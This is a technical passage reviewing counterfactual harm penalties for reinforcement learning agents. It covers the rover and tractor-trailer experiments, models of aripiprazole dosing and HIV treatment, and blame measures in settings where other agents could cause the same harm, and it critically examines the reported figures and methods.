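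*Look Back* (2026) trains agents using shared noise. Its imagined branches reuse the noise inferred from a real transition, so they differ only in the action. If the world model can be run backwards to recover the noise, then under suitable conditions the error in the counterfactual is at most a constant multiple of the model's errors. The conditions matter because being able to run the model backwards does not by itself rule out relabelled noise.

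### Three sources of error in the penalty

Wrong probabilities can bias the penalty in either direction. If the model overestimates how good the default is, the penalty includes harm the agent did not cause, while underestimating it lets real harm go unpenalised. Random errors in predicting individual outcomes do not cancel out, because the penalty counts losses but treats gains as zero. If two actions always have equal results but the estimated difference is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimated harm averages 0.5 even though the true harm is zero.

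The sepsis experiment of Oberst and Sontag shows how such an error can go unnoticed. They learned a model from 1,000 simulated patients, leaving out blood glucose and diabetes, and used it to train a treatment policy. Two standard evaluation methods and the Gumbel-max counterfactuals all rated this policy above the simulated physicians' policy, but new runs of the simulator showed that it was worse. Individual cases revealed the error. For one patient who had died, the model predicted a quick discharge if treatment had stopped, although her glucose was dangerously low. A harm penalty with the learned policy as its default would have penalised the physicians for deaths that their treatment did not cause.

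A designer can look for wrong probabilities by checking the model's predictions against data it has not seen, preferably from new cases in which someone follows the default policy. Experts can also review the cases with the largest estimated harm, since they may know about variables the model lacks.

**A wrong noise structure** can move the penalty anywhere within the bounds, which run from 0 to 0.2 for treatment 2. Checking predictions cannot reveal this error, and neither can the common test of averaging counterfactual rewards over many observed paths and comparing the result with the policy's true average reward. The bounds of Lally and colleagues and the Gumbel-max model both pass this test, but every compatible structure would pass it if the probabilities are right. The designer can only compute how far the penalty varies across structures, or find out what the noise consists of, for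 instance by developing an allergy test.

The model becomes more likely to mispredict the default policy's outcomes as the agent learns. The more the agent's behaviour departs from the default, the less recent data it has on the states the default would have reached, and the designer must decide what the model should assume about them. Oberst and Sontag assumed that any action never seen in a given state leads to death, which kept their learned policy away from untried actions. Making the same assumption about the default policy would make the agent less cautious. Nothing the agent does can be worse than a default that is assumed to kill the patient, so the estimated harm is zero. An optimistic assumption makes the penalty too large and keeps the agent close to the default.

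This error is fairly easy to detect. The designer can count how often the states and actions in the default policy's imagined runs appear in the data, or train several models and see whether they disagree about those states and actions. The designer can also follow the default policy in a small share of real cases, both to check the model and to collect new data.

### Replaying a simulator

In a simulator, the designer knows the noise, so they can compute the exact loss by replaying a case under the default policy with the same random numbers. They don't need Gumbel noise or bounds. Simulators are therefore a good place to test whether a penalty works as intended, as Vaskov and colleagues did with their rover.

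Each event has to use the same random number in both runs. If a program draws numbers in order from a single list, and braking uses one more number than steering, every later event in the braking run gets a different number than it does in the steering run. A pedestrian might then step into the road in one run but not the other, even though the car did nothing to cause the difference. Giving each pedestrian a separate list of numbers, indexed by time, prevents this.

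A replay is exact only for the simulated world. Two simulators could match the same traffic statistics and still pair outcomes differently, as models A and B do. The same problem therefore arises when the designer uses a simulator to estimate harm to real people.

### Judging an agent from its behaviour

An outside auditor may be unable to see the agent's model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an outsider can infer from the agent's decisions and their results. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

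In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. It then treats patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that the AI could have, both of which match the training data exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An outsider can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

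Without training data, the advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 could be anything from −1 to 1, but with the data it must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. If the internal model may be slightly wrong about the training environment, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range. But if the outsider knows only that something about the environment has changed, the range is again −1 to 1 and no decision can be ruled out.

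The outsider also can't determine exactly how much harm the agent expects from an action. With two outcomes, the limits are the same as those for a single decision, so an agent that knows all the survival rates could assign treatment 2 an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2. (The formula printed in the paper's theorem gives 0.3 to 0.5, which is the range for the share of patients who would survive under both actions.) These limits apply to the conditions in which the outsider has watched the agent. In new conditions, the survival rates may also change, and the outsider may not know which action the agent will take.

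A good record in training is therefore weak evidence that a harm-penalised agent will avoid harm under new conditions. Auditors need access to the causal model the agent uses to calculate its penalty, so they can run the model under those conditions and examine its assumptions about noise.

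## Tests with a simulated rover and a tractor-trailer

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) tested a limit on counterfactual harm with two simulated vehicles, a rover on a track and a truck parking its trailer. As far as they knew, nobody had applied counterfactual harm to constrained reinforcement learning before.

### When no policy can avoid a crash

Engineers often express a safety rule as a function g(s), which is positive when state s breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise. For a vehicle, g might be how far it has gone past the edge of the road. A conventional agent then maximises reward on condition that

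expected value of [ max over t of γᵗ g(s_t) ] ≤ 0

The maximum picks out the worst violation of the run, with later violations counting for less.

If some runs begin with the vehicle two metres from a wall at full speed, every policy will crash in those runs, so no policy can meet the condition. A penalty weight that adjusts during training then rises indefinitely and makes learning unstable. Designers usually avoid this by starting every run somewhere easy, such as at rest in the middle of the road. But an agent trained that way rarely encounters situations where a crash is only just avoidable, and it may handle them badly. In some environments, easy starts also can't keep the agent out of states where a crash is unavoidable, because another driver may force it into one.

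Vaskov and colleagues instead let training start anywhere and penalise only violations beyond those of a default policy, which brakes as hard as it can and so always meets the condition. They preferred a default policy to Beckers and colleagues' default utility because a designer would have to work out the utility from the vehicle's dynamics anyway.

### Three ways of comparing with braking

The simplest version requires the learned policy's average violation to be no larger than the default's. This averages over starting states, so the agent can offset a crash in one run by doing better in another. Suppose braking overshoots by 2 m in half of the runs and stops in time in the rest, an average of 1 m. A policy that overshoots by 0.5 m in the runs where braking fails is then allowed to overshoot by 1.5 m and hit the wall in the runs where braking would have been safe.

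The next version makes the comparison at every state the agent visits. Let L be the worst future violation under the learned policy, and B the worst future violation if the default policy took over at that state, both discounted. The clipped conditional average treatment effect, or CCATE, is

CCATE = E[L] − max{0, E[B]}

and training tries to keep it at or below zero. The clipping means that if braking would leave plenty of room, the agent doesn't have to leave as much. It only has to stay safe.

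CCATE still averages over the noise. Suppose there is ice either straight ahead or to the left, with equal probability. Braking overshoots by 2 m if the ice is ahead, and swerving left overshoots by 1.5 m if the ice is on the left. Each is safe in the other case. The average violation is 0.75 m for swerving and 1 m for braking, so CCATE is −0.25 and swerving is allowed.

The constraint that Vaskov and colleagues call HARM compares the two policies under the same noise:

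HARM = E[ max{0, L − max{0, B}} ]

Swerving does 1.5 m of harm if the ice is on the left, because braking would have stopped the vehicle in time, and none if the ice is ahead. The expected harm is 0.75 m, and the constraint requires zero, so it rules out swerving. HARM is stricter than CCATE because it clips each case before averaging.

L and B cover the whole future, so HARM also counts the delayed harm that the one-step formula of Richens and colleagues misses.

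### The training loop

The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. For the rover, each update has four steps.

1. The current policy drives 3,000 simulated rovers for 24 steps of half a second, while the program records the states and the noise.
2. At each state visited, the program goes back and runs the braking policy for five steps with the recorded noise.
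3. A neural network, trained to predict the braking policy's violations, estimates what would have happened after that.
4. The program computes the harm and adjusts the policy towards more reward and less weighted harm. It also updates the weight on harm.

After 15,000 updates, the rovers have driven about a billion steps.

The network's predictions also enter during the five replayed steps. Working backwards from the end of the replay, the program computes

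estimate(s) = max{ g(s), γ × [κ × estimate(s′) + (1 − κ) × V(s′)] }

where s′ is the next replayed state, V is the network's prediction and κ is a number between 0 and 1. V is an average over possible noise. With κ near 1 the estimate follows the recorded noise for all five steps, and with κ = 0 it does so for only one. The constraint in the experiments is therefore somewhere between a pure same-noise comparison and CCATE, and after two and a half seconds it relies on averages alone.

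The replays and additional networks lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the tractor-trailer. CCATE needs only the network. Vaskov and colleagues warn that the added time could be significant where the simulator is slow and the replay has to be long.

### The two tasks

The rover has to drive round a U-shaped corridor and stop within half a metre of a goal. Ground friction varies between 0.3 and 1.0 across runs, and the rover observes it only roughly. Its default policy brakes fully and steers towards the centre of the corridor. Half of the rovers start in states from which this policy would break the constraint.

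In the other task, a truck has to park its trailer without hitting anything. The truck can't observe the trailer's wheelbase, which varies at random. The default is to brake fully and hold the wheel still, which fails from 22% of the starting states. The constraint function here depends on the speed v as well as distance. When the truck hits something, the program multiplies the violation by 1 + v²/2, so faster collisions count as worse.

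Vaskov and colleagues trained ten agents for each task, all with PPO and an automatically adjusted weight. Two used published methods, Direct Behavior Specification and Instantaneous Constrained RL. The other eight used four kinds of constraint, each in two forms, one limiting the size of the violation or harm and the other its probability. The researchers then tested each agent from 20,000 random starts. In the table, "harm" is the probability that the agent did worse than braking would have under the same noise. "Success" is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal safely, counting only starts where braking would have been safe.

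| Constraint | Training starts | Rover, harm | Rover, success | Trailer, harm | Trailer, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Behavior Specification | Easy | 6% | 95% | 18% | 90% |
| Instantaneous Constrained RL | Easy | 9% | 93% | 20% | 89% |
| Ordinary limit, size | Easy | 10% | 92% | 18% | 90% |
| Ordinary limit, probability | Easy | 5% | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Average over starts, size | All | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
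| Average over starts, probability | All | 4% | 97% | 19% | 92% |
| CCATE, size | All | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| CCATE, probability | All | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| HARM, size | All | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| HARM, probability | All | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

### What the penalty changed

A HARM constraint performed best in both tasks. For the rover, limiting the probability of harm resulted in 2% harm and 99% success, compared with 4% and 97% for the best method that makes no comparison at each state. For the trailer, limiting the size of the harm resulted in 11% harm, compared with 14% for CCATE and 16% for the best conventional method. The HARM agent also had fewer violations than any other agent at every level of severity. It and the best conventional agent both stayed safe in 94% of the cases where braking would have been safe, but the conventional agent's collisions were worse.

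Averaging over starts failed in the way the theory predicts. In the trailer task, the agent with a limit on average size met its constraint but still did harm in 23% of runs. It was also one of the two best agents at escaping from states where braking would have failed. It apparently made the same trade as in the wall example, crashing in easy runs in exchange for doing better in hopeless ones.

The table has four matched comparisons between HARM, which compares outcomes under the same noise, and CCATE, which compares averages. For the rover, harm was 5% with HARM and 5% with CCATE in one comparison, and 2% and 3% in the other. For the trailer, it was 11% and 14% in one, and 17% and 18% in the other. HARM never did worse, but only one of the four gaps is larger than a percentage point, and the figures are rounded. Most of the improvement over the worst methods seems to come from making the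 comparison at every state, which both HARM and CCATE do.

The better form of HARM differed between the tasks, and Vaskov and colleagues plausibly explain why. Once a collision is unavoidable, the truck does zero harm only if it brakes at exactly the maximum, because braking any less makes the impact faster. PPO draws its actions from a normal distribution, so it can't easily produce that exact value. A limit on the probability of harm treats braking at 95% of the maximum like not braking at all, whereas a limit on the size of harm rewards braking close to the maximum. The rover's constraint ignores impact speed, and the rover can avoid doing harm by steering towards the centre.

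This also shows that agents can break a constraint even when it is satisfiable. The default policy does no harm, but none of the agents reached zero harm. In the trailer task, the best agent broke the constraint in 6% of the runs that braking would have completed safely. Those runs are 78% of the total, so they account for about 5 of the agent's 11 percentage points of harm. The other 6 come from starts where braking would also have led to a crash.

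### How much weight the margins can bear

With 20,000 test starts, the sampling error on each figure is below 0.3 percentage points. Training adds more uncertainty, because the same algorithm can produce noticeably different policies with different random seeds. The published tables give one figure per method and no spread across repeated runs. The rover trained with the probability form of CCATE stayed safe in 98% of the runs where braking would have kept it safe, but reached the goal in only 89%, while every other method reached it in at least 92%. This low figure seems to be an accident of training. If a single training run can shift a result that much, a lead of two or three points isn't reliable evidence that one method is better.

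The choice of measure also favours HARM, because the test measures harm relative to the same braking policy that the HARM agents used in training. Success in the trailer task depends less on that choice, and there HARM leads the next best method by one percentage point, 93% to 92%.

The four conventional agents trained only from easy starts and were then tested on hard ones, so their higher harm may partly reflect lack of practice with them. No agent trained from all starts under an ordinary constraint, so the experiment doesn't directly show that unavoidable crashes ruin ordinary training, which was the reason for changing the constraint.

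The researchers could read the noise directly from the simulator. Only the replays use the noise, and they happen only in training, so a real truck could use the finished policy unchanged. But the agent has learned to avoid harm only as the simulator defines it.

The hand-made default matters more. Trailer agents escaped at a rate of 6% to 9% from situations where braking would have failed, often enough to show that braking was not the best available response. An agent that failed to escape in those situations would have received no penalty. Vaskov and colleagues suggest adding evasive steering to the default, which would hold the agent to a higher standard.

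### Later answers to the same problem

Several later methods do not use a hand-made default. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate, for each state and action, the lowest peak danger that any later behaviour could achieve. A filter then changes the agent's proposed action as little as possible to keep that estimate within the safe range. If no action is safe, the filter favours the one with the lowest predicted peak. This standard is stricter than "no worse than braking" because the goal is the least harm available.

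The filter also lets the task policy train on reward alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that when one policy balances reward against a safety penalty, a small penalty weight permits violations and a large one makes the agent too cautious. Their simulated humanoid robot had a safety rate of 99.95% in a walking task and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. It also learned to fall away from the area where a person stood when a push was too strong to withstand. Vaskov and colleagues didn't test against filters of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test against HARM, so we don't know which works better.

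*Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes a similar switch, minimising the worst future violation wherever safety cannot be achieved. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) again restricts the starting conditions, but its agent learns which ones allow a safe policy while it learns the policy. In a physics simulator, the agent covered over 50% more of the difficult starting conditions than the best existing method.

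The closest successor to HARM handles several vehicles at once, which Vaskov and colleagues had left to future work. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) trains automated cars to merge onto a motorway among human drivers. Each car's responsibility is how much its action raises the risk of the worst outcomes above the risk under a safe reference policy. A learned model predicts how the other drivers would respond, so the method doesn't need recorded noise. It compares two levels of risk, however, and in this respect is closer to CCATE than to HARM. In dense traffic, it raised the success rate by 66% and cut the crash rate by 56%, relative to the best competing method on each measure. These gains are much larger than those for the rover and the truck, but CARGO also changes how the cars model one another and share rewards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the responsibility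 term.

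## Tests on drug dosing and HIV treatment

Vaskov and colleagues could replay a run in a simulator to see what braking would have done. A medical test of a harm penalty has to assume how the same patient would have responded to another treatment, because no one can observe that response.

### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

In an early demonstration, Richens and colleagues chose a daily dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They used a dose-response curve from Crippa and Orsini's *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (2016), fitted to five randomised trials. The outcome is the improvement in a patient's score on a 30-item scale of psychotic symptoms. The average gain over placebo rises from 8.1 points at 10 mg a day to a peak of 10.4 points at 19.3 mg, then declines slightly.

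For a single patient on dose a, the model is

improvement = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

where f is a fixed curve that makes the response level off, θ₁ and θ₂ vary from patient to patient, and ε covers everything else that affects the symptoms. The default is a dose of zero.

In the model, a patient has the same θ₁, θ₂ and ε at every dose. Her outcome at zero dose is just ε, so ε cancels when the harm formula compares that outcome with her outcome at dose a. The drug therefore harms her only if θ₁a + θ₂f(a) is negative.

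Near the peak, the average response hardly rises with the dose, but the spread of responses keeps widening, so the last few milligrams add little benefit and proportionally a lot of harm. An agent that ignores harm chooses 19.3 mg, and one with λ = 100 chooses 17.3 mg. With the parameters used by Richens and colleagues, 17.3 mg cuts expected harm by about 77% and the effect by 0.9%. They also report that a lower dose can cut harm by 90% for a 2% loss of effect. With the same parameters, a 90% cut takes a dose of about 16.3 mg.

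These are large percentages of a very small expected harm. At 19.3 mg it is about 0.005 points, compared with an average gain of 10.4, so it takes a λ of 100 to move the dose by 2 mg. The harm is so small partly because ε cancels when a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are compared. In the trials, the scores of patients on the same dose had standard deviations of 18 to 29 points. If a patient's two outcomes were instead independent, each with a standard deviation of 20, the expected harm would be about 6.8 points, over a thousand times larger. The trials can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

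A more basic problem is that Richens and colleagues treat the variances of θ₁ and θ₂, 0.03 and 0.10, as differences between patients, whereas in Crippa and Orsini's analysis they measure uncertainty about the average curve. More trials would shrink the variances towards zero, and the calculated harm with them, even if the drug still made just as many people worse. The example therefore shows how λ changes a choice within a given model, but it gives very little information about how many patients aripiprazole harms. It also leaves out side effects, which Crippa and Orsini mention as a reason to prefer a lower dose. They estimate that 10.4 mg gives 80% of the maximum effect.

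Richens and colleagues use the same model to argue that risk aversion can't replace harm aversion. They add a noise term, η(10 − 0.5a), which makes outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and has less effect as the dose rises. They state that an agent which penalises variance chooses a dose that is less effective and more harmful than 19.3 mg. Whether it is more harmful depends on how a patient's outcomes at different doses are related. A very risk-averse agent would choose about 16.7 mg. If η is a separate trait that a patient keeps at every dose, as the equation implies, the expected harm is 0.56 points at 16.7 mg and 0.87 at 19.3 mg, so the risk-averse choice does less harm. If one shared noise variable produces all the variation, as in the general formula they derive for harm, the figures are 0.14 and 0.10, and their claim holds. The distribution of outcomes at each dose is the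 same in both cases.

### Subtracting a harm rate from recorded outcomes

Li and colleagues apply a penalty to sequences of treatments, which the agent learns from past patients' records. Their method first adjusts the records.

1. For each treatment, a regression estimates the average outcome of patients in each state. A second regression, on the squared errors, estimates the variance.
2. Each record then gets a harm rate relative to a reference treatment. It comes from putting these estimates into the Gaussian copula formula given earlier, with an assumed correlation ρ between the two outcomes.
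3. The recorded outcome Y becomes Y − β × the harm rate.

The second stage is fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm for learning from fixed data. It first sets the value of every treatment in every state to zero. In each round, it takes the adjusted outcome of each record and adds the discounted value of the best treatment in the next state. It then fits a new value function to these totals. After the last round, the policy chooses the treatment with the highest value in each state.

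Suppose a strong drug has an average outcome of 6 and the reference drug has an average of 5, both with a standard deviation of 2. If ρ = 0, the strong drug's harm rate is 0.36. With β = 3 its adjusted average is 4.9, so an agent that considers only this step chooses the reference drug. If ρ = 0.9, the records would be the same, but the harm rate is 0.13 and the adjusted average is 5.6, so the agent chooses the strong drug.

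Li and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one, measured by discounted outcome minus penalty. The limit has three parts: one proportional to the error in the estimated harm rates, one that shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of records, and one that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They also prove that if few states have two treatments nearly tied for best, a policy with a small shortfall rarely chooses the wrong treatment, so it does about as much harm as the best penalised policy.

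Both theorems assume that the estimated harm rates approach the true ones as data accumulate, which requires the right value of ρ. If ρ is wrong, the first part of the bound never disappears, and at γ = 0.9 the formula multiplies the error by at least 400. The second theorem guarantees only that the harm stays close to that of the best policy for the chosen β, and that policy may still cause considerable harm. The proofs cover linear value functions, whereas the experiments use a small neural network.

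### Simulations in which both outcomes are known

Li and colleagues tested the method in two artificial environments, each with two actions. The state and outcome follow linear equations in one environment and non-linear equations in the other. They ran each test 100 times, with 1,000 patients and 20 steps per run. The harm in the table is the average size of the loss relative to action 0, calculated from both simulated outcomes rather than from the estimated harm rate.

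| Environment | β | Outcome | Change | Harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No penalty | 2.304 | | 0.126 | |
| Linear | 0.1 | 2.264 | −2% | 0.070 | −44% |
| Linear | 0.3 | 2.060 | −11% | 0.047 | −63% |
| Linear | 0.5 | 1.712 | −26% | 0.043 | −66% |
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.981 | −57% | 0.043 | −66% |
| Non-linear | No penalty | 3.780 | | 0.096 | |
| Non-linear | 0.6 | 3.741 | −1% | 0.067 | −30% |
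| Non-linear | 0.7 | 3.572 | −6% | 0.048 | −50% |
| Non-linear | 0.9 | 3.380 | −11% | 0.035 | −64% |

In both environments, a small penalty removes much of the harm while barely lowering the outcome. In the linear environment, however, raising the penalty from β = 0.5 to β = 0.9 leaves the harm unchanged and lowers the outcome to well below the 1.548 that random choice achieves. The main text reports a large cut in harm for a slight loss of outcome in the linear environment and labels this result β = 0.5, but the numbers match the supplement's entry for β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, the loss is 26%.

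The simulations don't test the problem that motivates the method, which is that a treatment can help patients on average and still harm some of them. The equations add the same noise to the outcome under either action, so everyone in a given state gains or loses the same amount. In the linear environment, action 1 changes the immediate outcome by −0.6 times the state, so it makes everyone in a positive state worse off at that step. A well-trained agent with no penalty would accept that loss only to improve later outcomes, because action 1 also raises the next state by 0.3. The penalty discourages accepting early losses for later gains, so at least part of the harm it prevents is a loss that the patient would have recovered later. The simulations also use ρ = 1, which is correct for these equations, so they don't show what happens when ρ is wrong.

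### The HIV study

The HIV data come from *The Health Gym* (2022), in which Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues trained a generative network on the records of 8,916 people with HIV. The network produced 8,916 synthetic patients, each with 60 monthly records. Li and colleagues sorted the main drug combinations into two groups and the companion-drug options into two more, which makes four possible treatments. They used one of the four as the reference without explaining why.

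The policy trained without a penalty had an average outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. The treatments in the data had an average outcome of 3.345. The table gives the results with a penalty, and the changes are relative to the policy without one.

| ρ | β | Harm rate | Change | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.122 | −54% | 5.324 | −12% |
| 0 | 5 | 0.081 | −70% | 5.112 | −16% |
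| 0 | 7 | 0.065 | −76% | 5.095 | −16% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.126 | −53% | 5.317 | −12% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.109 | −59% | 5.085 | −16% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.065 | −76% | 4.901 | −19% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.130 | −51% | 5.701 | −6% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.113 | −58% | 5.246 | −13% |
| 1 | 7 | 0.077 | −71% | 5.066 | −16% |

Li and colleagues summarise this as about 70% less harm at a comparable outcome when β exceeds 3. The 70% figure is fair, since the reductions average 68% across the six settings with β = 5 or β = 7. "Comparable" is generous, because the outcome falls by 13% to 19% in those settings. The policy without a penalty improves on the recorded treatments by 2.718 points, and adding the penalty removes 30% to 43% of that improvement.

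The figures also fit poorly with the objective. An agent with β = 3 should give up at most 3 points of outcome for each unit reduction in the harm rate. With ρ = 0, it gave up 0.739 points to lower the harm rate by 0.146, or about 5 points per unit. Its outcome minus three times its harm rate is 4.96, compared with 5.26 for the policy trained without a penalty. The policy without a penalty does better on this measure in five of the nine settings. Training discounts later months and the evaluation doesn't, so the two need not agree exactly. Even so, if the penalised policies often score worse on their own objective, either the training or the measurement was poor.

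### Scoring a policy with its own harm estimate

No record contains the outcome of the treatment a patient didn't receive, so Li and colleagues score each policy by its estimated harm rate, the same quantity that the penalty uses. This favours the penalised policy even when the penalty achieves nothing. Suppose two treatments work equally well and each harms 30% of patients, but estimation error makes one appear to harm 20% and the other 40%. The penalised agent always chooses the first and is scored at 20%. An agent with no penalty chooses between them at random and is scored at 30%. Harm appears to fall by a third, although the true rate is 30% under both policies. An error in ρ has the same effect, because it changes both the penalty and the score.

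The baselines for the penalised policies are also unclear. The policy without a penalty has a harm rate of 0.268 at every ρ. The policy itself doesn't depend on ρ, but the harm formula does, so the harm rate should change, as it did for the strong drug above. The harm rates of the random policy and of the recorded treatments are constant too. The supplement lists ρ values of 0, 0.5 and 1 but gives no reason for the constant figures. The simplest explanation is that Li and colleagues calculated these harm rates once and reused them. In that case, at most one of the table's three blocks compares harm rates calculated with the same ρ. If they used ρ = 0, for example, the reductions at ρ = 1 are probably too large, since the policy without a penalty would also have had a lower harm rate there.

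The outcome figures come only from months in which the recorded treatment matches the policy's choice, with each month weighted by how rare that treatment is in the whole dataset. This weighting doesn't adjust for doctors giving different treatments to patients in different conditions. If doctors tended to agree with the policy about patients who were already doing well, the policy would look better than it is. The evaluation also starts each month from the condition the patient's recorded treatment left them in, so it doesn't show what would happen to someone who stayed on the new policy for 60 months.

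The penalty also misses delayed harm, such as drug resistance that develops a year later, because it compares outcomes within a single month. It counts a trivial loss the same as a serious one. The supplement derives a version that penalises the size of the loss, but reports no tests of it.

The synthetic patients add further doubt, because agents trained on the real and synthetic HIV records often recommended different drugs when Kuo and colleagues compared them. The agent trained on synthetic data chose one combination 24% of the time, while the other agent never chose it. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the data may lack important variables, such as the virus's genome and whether patients take their medicine. Li and colleagues' method assumes that no such hidden variable affects both treatment and outcome. Kuo and colleagues still consider the dataset useful for developing algorithms,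 which is roughly how the HIV study uses it.

Some of these problems would be easy to fix. Li and colleagues could score every policy, including the one without a penalty, at all three values of ρ, using harm rates estimated from patients held out of training. They could also report Kallus's bounds, which don't depend on ρ. The most informative test would use a simulator in which patients in the same state respond differently to the same drug, because the true harm would be known and the designer could deliberately give the agent the wrong ρ.

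## Tests where someone else could have caused the outcome

The rover, the truck and the treatment policies were each the only decision-maker in their tests. When other people or machines can cause the same harm, a badly designed penalty lets an agent do damage that someone else was about to do, or stand by while they do it.

### A forest that will burn anyway

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, built a small test of the first failure. An agent is camping in a dry forest. A safe campsite earns 10 points. An unsafe one is easier to reach and earns 20, but camping there starts a forest fire, which subtracts 100 points. If the agent doesn't start a fire, a pyromaniac eventually will. The agent's total is −100 if it doesn't camp, −90 if it camps safely and −80 if it camps unsafely, so an agent that maximises reward burns down the forest.

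Penalising total counterfactual harm wouldn't change this, because the forest burns even if the agent camps safely. The harm is therefore zero, as in Alice's robbery of Bob. Herlau instead penalises the agent for being an actual cause of the fire. He uses an older and more liberal version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, under which the unsafe campfire is a cause even if the pyromaniac also lights a fire.

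The pyromaniac's fire is also an actual cause when it happens, so the agent needs a way to tell which causes it can influence. Herlau bases this on time. Let T(s, a) be the number of steps the agent expects to pass before an event if it takes action a in state s. Then

blame = 1 − T(s, a) / T⁺(s)

where T⁺(s) is the longest delay the agent could have achieved, either from the present state or from an earlier one (minus the steps since then). If the agent could have delayed a fire for 40 steps and its action brings the fire in 2, its blame is 0.95.

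Including earlier states in T⁺ stops an agent from escaping blame by behaving well between a bad action and its effect. But blame doesn't accumulate, so a driver who is usually reckless gets no blame for an accident that happens on a day when he drives safely.

If the forest burned during a run, the agent receives −100 multiplied by the largest blame among the actual causes at the end, instead of the full −100. Herlau trained 50 agents with this reward and 50 with ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state. The pyromaniac had a 10% chance of starting a fire at each step.

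| Chance that an action works | Return, Q-learning | Return, penalised agent | Blame for its own fire | Blame for the pyromaniac's fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −80.0 | −90.0 | 0.989 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | −82.3 | −90.6 | 0.741 | 0.016 |

The returns are calculated from the original rewards, without the penalty, so the penalised agent's lower return reflects the reward it gives up by camping safely. If actions always succeed, subtracting the penalty gives unsafe camping a score of 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 and safe camping a score of 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The penalty therefore changed the agent's behaviour for the intended reason.

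The first column of the table is Herlau's parameter p_A, the probability that an action takes effect. His text defines it as the probability that an action has no effect, but the experiments can't have used that definition, because at p_A = 1 neither agent could ever camp and both returns would be −100.

The experiment is an easy test of the causal part of the method. Herlau supplied the causal model and the rules that connect it to the states, so the agent had to learn only which causes it could influence. A run also ends with the first fire. When the agent starts that fire, the pyromaniac normally hasn't acted yet, and the model records him as having done nothing. Even the but-for test on this record would identify the agent as the cause.

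A designer could also have obtained the same behaviour by subtracting a little over 10 points for unsafe camping. Herlau accepts that other changes to the reward would work here. He argues that such changes should come from a causal analysis, but he did not test a second environment where a hand-set penalty would fail.

When a run ends before an event has happened, the blame estimate also depends on a guess about how much later the event would have come. Herlau assumes about 10 steps, which is also the pyromaniac's average waiting time. Under the formula, a much longer guess would make burning the forest look like a good way to delay the pyromaniac, and the method would blame his fire on an agent that camped safely. Herlau reports that the method was robust to other choices.

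### Standing by

The forest burns in every run, whichever agent is camping in it. The penalised agent couldn't stop the pyromaniac, so the results don't show whether it would have tried. Suppose we add a ranger the agent can call, who would delay the pyromaniac's fire from 10 steps to 40. The table compares Herlau's blame with two versions of counterfactual harm, counting the loss of the forest as 1. The default is to camp safely and not call.

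| Case | Total harm | Harm with the pyromaniac's action held fixed | Herlau's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent burns the forest before the pyromaniac does | 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| Both start fires in the same step | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| The agent camps safely and doesn't call the ranger | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Herlau's blame is high in all three cases because it compares the agent's action with whatever would have delayed the event most. An agent trained on it should call the ranger if it loses less than 75 points by calling. This comparison also makes the measure very demanding. In a world with many pyromaniacs, the agent would be to blame for every fire it could have delayed, however many points it would have lost by doing so. Those lost points count only when the agent chooses its action.

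Comparing an action's effect with the average effect of all the agent's possible actions removes the need for a supplied causal model but weakens the penalty. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, trained a network to separate the changes an agent causes from those that would normally happen. One branch predicts the next change in the image from the current image alone, and a second branch, which also receives the action, predicts the rest. The agent's effect is the actual change minus the average change over all its possible actions. The network learned to distinguish the agent from a spider moving at random, and it identified moving boxes the agent pushed and distant lights it switched on as the agent's effects.

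Corcoll and colleagues used this measure to reward exploration, but it would make a poor penalty because it penalises a harmful action less when more of the agent's other actions are also harmful. In one of their examples, an agent near a bomb loses health if it moves left or stays still, but not if it moves right. The average loss over the three actions is two thirds of the damage, so the formula attributes only the remaining third to staying still. If nine of ten actions were equally harmful, it would attribute only a tenth to each of the nine.

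When two agents do harm together, both may escape the penalty. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how far one moving agent restricts another:

responsibility of i for j = (V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected

V is the size of the set of accelerations that would keep j out of a collision. V_actual is its size given what i does, and V_expected is its size if i makes the move people would normally expect. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of her safe options has a responsibility of 0.3. If she slows down to let it pass, her responsibility is negative, about −0.1, because she has given the robot more room.

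Suppose two robots accelerate from opposite sides towards a person standing between them. She has no safe move, yet each robot has a responsibility of 0 because the other would have hit her anyway. George and colleagues point this out themselves and recommend measuring group responsibility in such cases. If a designer used the individual measure as a penalty, the robots could crush her without being penalised.

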